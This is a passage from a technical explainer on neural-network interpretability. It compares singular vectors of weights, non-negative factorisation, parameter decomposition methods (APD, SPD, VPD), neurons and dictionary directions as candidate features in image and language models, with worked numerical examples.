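$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first product the factors are the mixtures (2, 1) and (1, 2), and in the second they are the separate channels. Zeros can make the factorisation unique, as they do in the four-row table above, but this is not guaranteed. Asking for three factors instead of two can also change all of them, whereas the first two singular components stay the same however many a researcher keeps.

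### Singular vectors as a map of neurons

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, splits its first two layers into two branches that can't exchange information. During training, black-and-white stripe detectors developed in one branch and colour detectors in the other. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) investigated whether ordinary networks have the same division even without separate branches. They took the absolute values of the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers and computed their SVD.

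The leading dimension separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to be frequency. A version of the network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, had the same leading dimension. These names came from looking at plots of the neurons, and the plots label both dimensions with question marks. The second dimension suggested that a network with more than two branches would divide them by frequency as well as colour. A small network with four branches did so, developing a high-frequency black-and-white branch, a mid-frequency branch that was mostly black and white, a mid-frequency colour branch and a low-frequency colour branch.

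Here a singular vector is a list of coordinates for neurons. Two neurons with similar coordinates tend to connect strongly to the same neurons in the next layer, whether they excite or inhibit them. That is a different claim from saying that the layer detects "colour" along the vector, because the network never multiplies anything by the absolute values of its weights. A two-pixel layer shows how much difference this makes:

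$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad |W| = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer $W$ amplifies brightness and contrast equally, by √2, whereas $|W|$ has a gain of 2 for brightness and 0 for contrast. The SVD of $|W|$ correctly shows that both pixels connect equally strongly to both neurons, but it misrepresents what the layer responds to.

### Weights as a sum of learned components

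Unlike NMF and the SVD, parameter decomposition takes into account which parts of a layer the network needs for a particular input. It writes the weights as a sum of simple components and trains these components so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

The motivation is superposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use a toy network that squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

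$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

Few of the five inputs are nonzero at the same time, so the network can store them as the corners of a pentagon, which are the columns of $W$. A natural decomposition has five components, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. When only the third input is nonzero, the network needs only the third component.

The SVD can't find these components because it gives at most two for a matrix with two rows. If the columns have length one and form a regular pentagon, both singular values are √2.5 (about 1.58), so even the two directions it returns are arbitrary.

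Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a set of components $P_c$, each as large as the whole network, and trains them with three loss terms:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's real weights.
- The minimality loss compares the network's output with the output from only the $k$ components that matter most for the current input. APD estimates how much each one matters from gradients.
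- The simplicity loss adds up $\lambda^p$ over the singular values $\lambda$ of the components in use, with $p$ between 0 and 1.

The simplicity loss favours components with few nonzero singular values. With $p = 0.5$, singular values of 1 and 0 give a loss of 1, while 0.7 and 0.7 give a loss of 1.67, although the two matrices are about equally large.

APD needs a lot of computation because every component has as many parameters as the network. In the worst case, the amount grows with the square of the network's size. It also needs careful tuning, particularly of $k$, which nobody would know in advance for a real network.

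Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced both problems. Their method, SPD, builds each layer matrix from pieces of the form $u_cv_c^T$, so each piece has one input and one output direction, like a singular component. But the directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Each piece of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix takes 2,048 numbers to specify.

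For each input $x$, small auxiliary networks predict how important each piece is, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can end up at any strength, so the output must be correct whether or not the piece is there. The full loss is

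$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$$

The first term is the same as in APD. The next two penalise changes in the output when SPD weakens pieces, either in all layers at once or in one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, so that SPD treats as many pieces as possible as removable.

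### Results on toy networks

Since the right answer is known for the toy network, the researchers could compare each column of $W$ with the best-matching component. For a perfect match, the cosine similarity and the ratio of the two lengths would both be 1.

| Toy network | APD similarity | APD length ratio | SPD similarity | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
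| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods recover more components than the SVD could, and SPD largely removes APD's tendency to make them too small.

A second toy network has to compute $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 components, one for each input. APD also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 components, while SPD split it into 50 that were all active together and so were effectively a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because $k$ was poorly chosen. SPD's result also depends on its settings. When $\beta_3$ is too large, SPD too gives roughly one component per input, though the network's outputs become less accurate. In deeper toy networks, SPD's results varied with the random starting point.

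Another experiment shows what these methods would miss in a search for visual features. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the two halves of the pentagon network. SPD split it into two pieces, even though five features pass through it. If $c_1, \dots, c_5$ are the corners of the pentagon, then

$$I = \tfrac{2}{5}\left(c_1c_1^T + c_2c_2^T + \dots + c_5c_5^T\right)$$

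so a decomposition with one piece per feature does exist. But when only the first feature is present, its piece passes on just 40% of the signal, and the network needs the other pieces to supply the rest. Making every piece 2.5 times larger would fix this, but the pieces would no longer add up to the identity. The method therefore has to treat the whole matrix as one step.

Braun and colleagues accept this consequence. They describe components as steps in the network's algorithm rather than as properties of the input. A step that the network applies to every image may not correspond to any visual pattern a person could name.

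### From toy networks to language models

Larger tests have used language models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2-small and located pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Its method, VPD, looks for the combination of weakened pieces that damages the output most, rather than weakening pieces at random, which makes a piece less likely to seem unimportant by chance. In the attention layers, VPD found pieces spread over several heads, which an SVD of one head at a time, as in the work on CLIP, can't find.

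*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends parameter decomposition to Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, with 36,864 components for each. Training used 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). By comparison, an ordinary computer can find the SVD of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix in seconds without any data.

A search in October 2026 found no parameter decomposition of an image classifier, although the loss terms don't restrict the method to text. In a convolutional network, however, a piece of the weights could matter at one position in the image but not another, so the importance function would need to give a value for every position.

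### Comparing the methods

| Method | Constraint | Data needed to find the parts | Uniqueness | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of the weights | perpendicular directions, either sign | none | unique except for signs and ties | ImageNet classifiers and CLIP |
| One-sided NMF | non-negative channel weights, chosen number of factors | none | not guaranteed | selected neurons in four ImageNet classifiers |
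| SVD of absolute weights | perpendicular directions, ignores whether weights excite or inhibit | none | unique except for signs and ties | first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 |
| Parameter decomposition | parts add up to the weights, few needed per input | many inputs during training | not guaranteed, can vary with settings and starting point | language models up to Qwen-3-8b |

Because parameter decomposition needs data, it has a problem that Gentile and colleagues hoped to avoid by analysing weights. It evaluates a component by whether the network needs it on the training inputs. If a classifier has a mechanism for recognising snow but the training pictures contain none, the loss does not favour separating that mechanism from the rest of the weights. The SVD avoids this problem because it uses only the weights, but it does not show which directions the network uses together.

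## Whether singular vectors are the network's features

A layer with 64 output channels has infinitely many output directions, and the SVD picks out at most 64 of them. The individual neurons give another 64, and a learned dictionary can contain thousands. Networks are commonly thought to represent features as directions, a view described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and supported partly by word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". All three sets of directions fit this view, so it doesn't determine which directions are the features. A single neuron may encode a concept (local coding), or a pattern across many neurons may encode it (distributed coding), a distinction that *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces back to the 1980s.

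### Learning one mode at a time

Praggastis and colleagues base their case for singular vectors partly on work by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) on how shallow networks learn. In their summary, such a network learns the hierarchy of categories in its data, and its singular vectors and singular values capture this knowledge.

A network of two linear layers with no ReLU is enough to see how this could happen. Make a table of the correlations between each input value and each correct output, and take its SVD. Each component, or mode, pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the data link the two. Suppose that the input values are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that both layers start out small, equally strong and lined up with the modes. Gradient descent then trains each mode separately, and the strength $a$ that the network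 has learned for a mode grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

Learning is slow while $a$ is small, then speeds up, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. If $a$ starts at 0.001, the network learns half of a mode of strength 4 in 1.04 units of time and half of a mode of strength 1 in 3.45. At time 2, it has learned nearly all of the strong mode and 5% of the weak one. The network therefore learns the modes one by one, strongest first, and their input patterns become the input directions of the first layer.

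This derivation is a good reason to expect the singular vectors of a linear network to reflect its data. Whether a person would recognise them depends on the data, since a mode could combine sledges and snow if the two nearly always appear together. The derivation fails once there is a ReLU between the layers, because the network no longer learns the modes separately. Similarly, the neural feature ansatz has been proved for linear networks but has counterexamples for ReLU networks.

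### What gets through ReLU

Praggastis and colleagues also write that only activations aligned with the top singular vectors persist past ReLU. They credit this finding to Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, but what that paper proves is weaker. It asks how closely a layer $\text{ReLU}(Wx)$ can be imitated by one whose matrix $L$ has at most $k$ nonzero singular values:

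$$r_k = \min_{\text{rank}\,L \le k}\ \max_{\lVert x\rVert \le 1}\ \lVert \text{ReLU}(Wx) - \text{ReLU}(Lx)\rVert$$

Dittmer and colleagues prove that $r_k \le s_{k+1}$. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so keeping only the top $k$ components changes the output after ReLU by no more than it changes the output before ReLU. The theorem therefore guarantees that weak components have little effect on the output, but ReLU may still remove strong signals.

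The direction that a layer amplifies most may not produce the strongest output after ReLU. In the two-pixel layer from the first section, the evenly dark picture (−1, −1) lies along the most amplified direction. The linear map turns it into (−3, −9), and ReLU sets both numbers to zero. The picture (1, −1) lies along the weaker direction. The linear map turns it into (3, −1), and ReLU changes that to (3, 0), which is nearly as strong as before.

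The claim about persistence is closer to a hypothesis, which Dittmer and colleagues base on experiments with small fully connected networks. They suggest that only a few of an input's correlations with a layer's singular vectors matter much to the layer's output. Building on this idea, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on CIFAR-10. They then repeatedly deleted the smallest singular value from whichever layer the deletion harmed least, retraining briefly along the way. Accuracy started at about 52% and didn't fall permanently below 50% until the layers were down to 18, 8 and 6 components. An ordinary network with a similar number of weights, and layers of 20, 9 and 7 neurons, reached only about 40%.

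This is good evidence that a small subspace is enough for each layer, but weaker evidence about individual singular vectors, because the retraining could rotate the remaining directions. Dittmer and colleagues define singular values for ReLU layers but note that there is no straightforward way to generalise the decomposition itself, so there are no "ReLU singular vectors" to examine.

### Patterns that recur across networks

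Singular vectors shared by separately trained networks would be unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for such shared vectors in VGG-type networks.

Guth and Ménard first looked for spatial patterns in the filters. They split every filter in a layer into single-channel slices and computed the eigenvectors of the slices' covariance, which are the input singular vectors of a table with one slice per row. From the second layer on, the leading patterns were much the same in every layer, and they recurred for filters of 3, 5 and 7 pixels and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When they fixed five of these patterns and their negatives as the only spatial filters and let the network learn only how to mix channels, the network kept most of its accuracy.

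The same patterns, slightly distorted, appeared when the training pictures had random labels, so they seem to come from photographs in general and from the architecture rather than from the classes. Recurrence alone is also weak evidence that a network has learned a feature, because the waves in the second section recur in every convolutional layer with wrap-around edges, including untrained ones.

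Channels are harder to compare because each layer's neurons set the axes for the next layer, and these axes differ between training runs. Guth and Ménard found the rotation that best matched one network's activations to the other's, applied it to the weights, and compared the eigenvectors of $W^TW$, which are the input directions of $W$. The leading eigenvectors matched across different random starts and across training sets with no classes in common, though less well in deeper layers. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and on random labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is roughly the most that the limited number of neurons allows.

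Some of these matches may be weaker than they look. The plots of individual eigenvectors reach their darkest shade at five times the similarity expected by chance. In 1,000 dimensions, that is a cosine similarity of only 0.16. Two directions this similar are certainly related, but they may otherwise have little in common.

The experiments also show that near-ties are a practical problem, since spatial patterns with similar eigenvalues sometimes swapped places in the ranking. Comparisons of individual channel eigenvectors can be unstable for the same reason, which is partly why Guth and Ménard also compared whole covariance matrices.

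One finding from this line of work counts against treating individual neurons as the network's features. Guth and Ménard report that, in earlier work by Guth and others, new networks generated from only the covariances of a trained network's weights could perform similarly to the original. A covariance matrix records the input directions and their gains but not the individual neurons, so the layer's particular neurons can't have been essential to that performance. Still, Guth and Ménard say that the channel eigenvectors are hard to visualise and interpret, and they don't try to name any of them.

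### Two features at 60 degrees

A layer's singular vectors can miss every feature the layer detects, even when it has only two. Suppose that "fur" is the direction (1, 0) and "grass" is (1/2, √3/2). The angle between them is 60 degrees, which is plausible for two textures made of thin strands. The layer has one neuron for each:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & \sqrt{3}/2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad WW^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

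The matrix $WW^T$ multiplies (1, 1) by 1.5 and (1, −1) by 0.5, so the singular values of $W$ are √1.5 ≈ 1.22 and √0.5 ≈ 0.71. One input direction is the sum of the two features, divided by √3 to give it length one, and the other is their difference, "fur minus grass".

| Picture | Two neurons | Neurons after a bias of −0.5 and ReLU | Signal along the sum | Signal along the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
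| fur | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| grass | (0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| both | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) | 1.73 | 0 |

With the bias and ReLU, this layer separates fur from grass perfectly. The SVD doesn't find a direction for either one, because it uses only the linear map and its directions must be perpendicular.

Exemplar images would hide the mistake. The image with the strongest positive signal along the difference shows fur, and the one with the strongest negative signal shows grass. A person would naturally label the two ends "fur" and "grass", then wrongly predict a strong signal for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The signal for that photograph is zero because fur and grass are both fully present and cancel.

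The SVD does better when one feature dominates. If the layer amplifies fur twice as strongly as grass, the top direction is 7 degrees from fur, and if it amplifies fur ten times as strongly, the top direction is a quarter of a degree away. But the second direction has to be perpendicular to the first, so it stays at least 30 degrees from grass. So even when the top singular vector is named accurately, the lower ones may not match features as closely.

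A linear network trained to reproduce this matrix under the earlier conditions would learn the sum first and the difference later. The singular vectors would then correctly describe the stages of learning, even though the task has one output for fur and another for grass.

### More features than dimensions

*From superposition to sparse codes* quotes Smolensky's 1990 definition of superposition, in which the vector for several things together is the sum of their separate vectors. These vectors don't have to be perpendicular, and in recent work on neural networks "superposition" usually means that they can't all be, because there are more features than dimensions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that some directions must then respond to more than one feature, and that networks use nonlinear steps to limit the interference between features.

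ReLU can separate three features that share two dimensions. If the features are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, each has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. When only the first feature is present, the three signals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are present together, the signals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The layer still identifies the right features but at half strength, so the arrangement works best when features rarely occur together.

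An SVD of this layer gives two perpendicular directions for three features, and at most one of those directions can match a feature. The two singular values are also equal, as in the pentagon network in the previous section, so it's possible that neither direction matches a feature. How serious this problem is for image classifiers depends on how many features they store in superposition, which nobody can count directly.

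### Why neurons have a special role

In a linear network, we could rotate a layer's outputs and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the network's output. This isn't possible with ReLU in between. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Each neuron has its own cut-off, so training can benefit from giving a feature its own neuron, as in the fur and grass layer.

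Praggastis and colleagues accept that this partly explains why directions close to single neurons tend to be meaningful. They reply that the network learned its linear maps under these constraints, so an important feature must be scaled up to persist. But scaling features doesn't make them perpendicular. Amplifying fur and grass tenfold would leave both of that layer's singular vectors unchanged.

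ReLU creates another difficulty for the SVD because it prevents the next layer's inputs from being negative. If the top input direction has a positive weight on every channel, every other input direction must have both positive and negative weights to be perpendicular to it. These other directions are contrasts, such as "fur minus grass", and no picture can produce an activation vector that points exactly along one.

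The argument that individual neurons are the features is weaker in vision transformers than in VGG-16. No ReLU acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with them. Neurons are therefore a weaker alternative to the vision-transformer singular vectors that Gentile and colleagues labelled with SITH.

### Random and rotated directions

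An early experiment suggested that neurons weren't special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and found the test pictures that gave the highest value along each of several directions, some of which were single neurons and others random. They did the same with AlexNet and ImageNet pictures.

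In both cases, the pictures for a random direction had as much in common with one another as those for a neuron. Szegedy and colleagues described one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" and one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

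They judged the pictures by eye, without a score and without hiding which directions were random. Almost any direction might pass this test, because pictures that all give extreme values along one direction tend to have similar activation vectors, and a trained network gives similar vectors to pictures that look alike. A coherent set of pictures is therefore very little evidence that a singular vector is one of the network's features, unless random directions from the same layer give less coherent sets.

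*Network Dissection* used a stricter test and got the opposite result. Its dataset, Broden, has pictures with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures. For each neuron, the researchers set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and marked the region of each picture above it. They then compared these regions with the regions for each concept:

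$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in either region}}$$

with both counts added up over the dataset. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If a neuron's regions cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 200 and they share 30, the score is 30/270 = 0.11, which passes easily. The layer's total is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

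The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated network could still classify just as well, because a compensating rotation before the next layer restores the original signals. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, reports a significant drop for both networks tested.

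The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether a handful of extreme pictures look alike, while *Network Dissection* tested whether a direction picks out the right region across a whole dataset. A random direction can pass the first test and fail the second, so the second is better evidence about what a direction detects. However, it is less reliable at labelling simple patterns. When people checked its labels for neurons they could interpret, they accepted 71% in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden has few suitable words for the colours and textures that neurons respond to.

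A basis of singular vectors is also a rotation of the neurons, but not a random one, so we can't assume the 80% loss applies to it. Running the same count on neurons, singular vectors and random directions would show whether it does. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) offers another way to compare them. It replaces the human participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments with a measure of how similar pictures look, which makes it easy to score any direction.

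### Neurons against a dictionary

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with dictionary directions in three experiments with 481 participants, before their click test with vision transformers. Participants did the two-picture choice task from Borowski and colleagues' study, with nine strongly activating pictures and nine contrasting ones as references.

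The dictionary directions came from CRAFT, a method by Fel and colleagues that applies non-negative matrix factorisation to activations instead of weights, with each factor giving one direction. For each of 80 neurons per network, Colin and colleagues took the 300 pictures that activated it most and fitted ten directions to the activations of the neuron's whole layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest on those pictures.

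The contrasting pictures in the second and third experiments were chosen from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones, to control for success by elimination.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons (%) | Dictionary directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, without the control | ResNet50 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| II, with the control | ResNet50 | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| III, with the control | VGG16 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

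All three differences were statistically significant, and the advantage increased in deeper layers. Judging by gradients, the dictionary directions were also at least as important to the class scores as their paired neurons. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials themselves and found that the control had only partly worked.

This is the best evidence that people can understand some directions more easily than neurons, but the design favours the dictionary. The researchers fitted each dictionary to the pictures that most strongly activated one neuron, then kept the most common of its ten directions. The result therefore shows that these pictures often contain a more coherent subset. Colin and colleagues say that dictionaries fitted to a layer's full activations still need testing. The comparison didn't include random directions or singular vectors.

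They also measured how close each dictionary direction $d$ is to a single neuron, using an index for a layer of $p$ neurons:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}$$

Here $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $d$, and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the length of $d$. In a layer of four neurons, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. A direction with random, normally distributed entries would score about 0.2 in a wide layer, so these directions spread over many neurons but are closer to single neurons than random directions are. Colin and colleagues take ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition. The same index, which can be computed without images, would show whether singular vectors are also closer to single neurons than random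 directions are.

### Singular vectors of activations

Decomposing a layer's activations instead of its weights at least restricts the analysis to signals that real pictures produce. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023) did this with Inception V3 in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, averaging each channel over all positions before taking the SVD.

They didn't rely on the singular values to rank the directions, because a direction can vary a lot between pictures without affecting the prediction. They multiplied each picture's signal along a direction by the rate at which the class score changes along it. A signal of 10 with a rate of 0.01 gives 0.1, while a signal of 2 with a rate of 0.5 gives 1, so the weaker signal ranks higher. For class $k$, the final score of a direction is

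$$z_k = \frac{g_k - g_k^-}{\sigma_k^-}$$

where $g_k$ is the average product for pictures of the class, and $g_k^-$ and $\sigma_k^-$ are the average and standard deviation for all other pictures.

Singular vectors of weights need this kind of correction even more, because the gain along an input direction doesn't measure how strongly that direction is present in real pictures.

Graziani and colleagues began by assuming that concept vectors should be perpendicular, to keep the concepts as separate as possible. They then added a step that produces new directions, which don't have to be perpendicular. They take the pictures with the highest signals along a singular vector, sort their activations into clusters, and use the average of each cluster as a new direction. They added this step because of superposition. If a network has more features than neurons, perpendicular axes can't separate them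 all.

The top singular vectors for "zebra" and "bubble" each seemed to represent one concept. The one for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws, and clustering split it into one direction for the graphics of the police logo and another for dog fur. This is a real example of the mixing in the fur and grass layer, although three classes are too few to show how common it is. The clustering result also depends on a distance threshold, set by the researcher, that determines how finely the pictures are divided.

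Sparse autoencoders don't require directions to be perpendicular and can learn far more of them than a layer has neurons. Colin and colleagues' later click test used directions from these autoencoders, so people can recognise at least some of what they find in vision transformers. For the comparison with neurons, however, Colin and colleagues preferred non-negative factors, because autoencoders are sensitive to their training settings and can learn directions with negative entries, which no activation after ReLU can match. Singular vectors can also have negative entries, but an SVD has no training settings and gives the same answer every time, apart from signs and ties.

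### Replies on behalf of the weights

The main practical argument for decomposing weights is still that it needs no pictures and no training, whereas CRAFT's directions can change depending on which 300 pictures are used. Decomposing weights may be the only one of these methods that is easy to apply for someone who has a network's weights but not its training data.

Its defenders also point out that the decomposition is exact, while a dictionary of activations usually leaves some error. But exactness doesn't favour singular vectors over other perpendicular directions. For any complete set of perpendicular input directions $q_i$ of length one,

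$$W = (Wq_1)q_1^T + (Wq_2)q_2^T + \dots$$

so a random rotation also gives an exact decomposition. In the fur and grass layer, the singular vectors reproduce the matrix perfectly and still match neither feature.

What the SVD adds is that the output directions are perpendicular too. The squared length of the output then splits into separate contributions:

$$\lVert Wx\rVert^2 = s_1^2(v_1\cdot x)^2 + s_2^2(v_2\cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

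For the picture of fur, the sum direction contributes 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 and the difference direction contributes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The total is 1.25, the same as 1² + 0.5² from the two neurons. Unless some singular values are equal, no other set of perpendicular input directions has perpendicular outputs, so the SVD is the natural way to measure how much signal passes through a linear map. But this measure doesn't cover the bias and ReLU, which are the steps that separate fur from grass in this layer.
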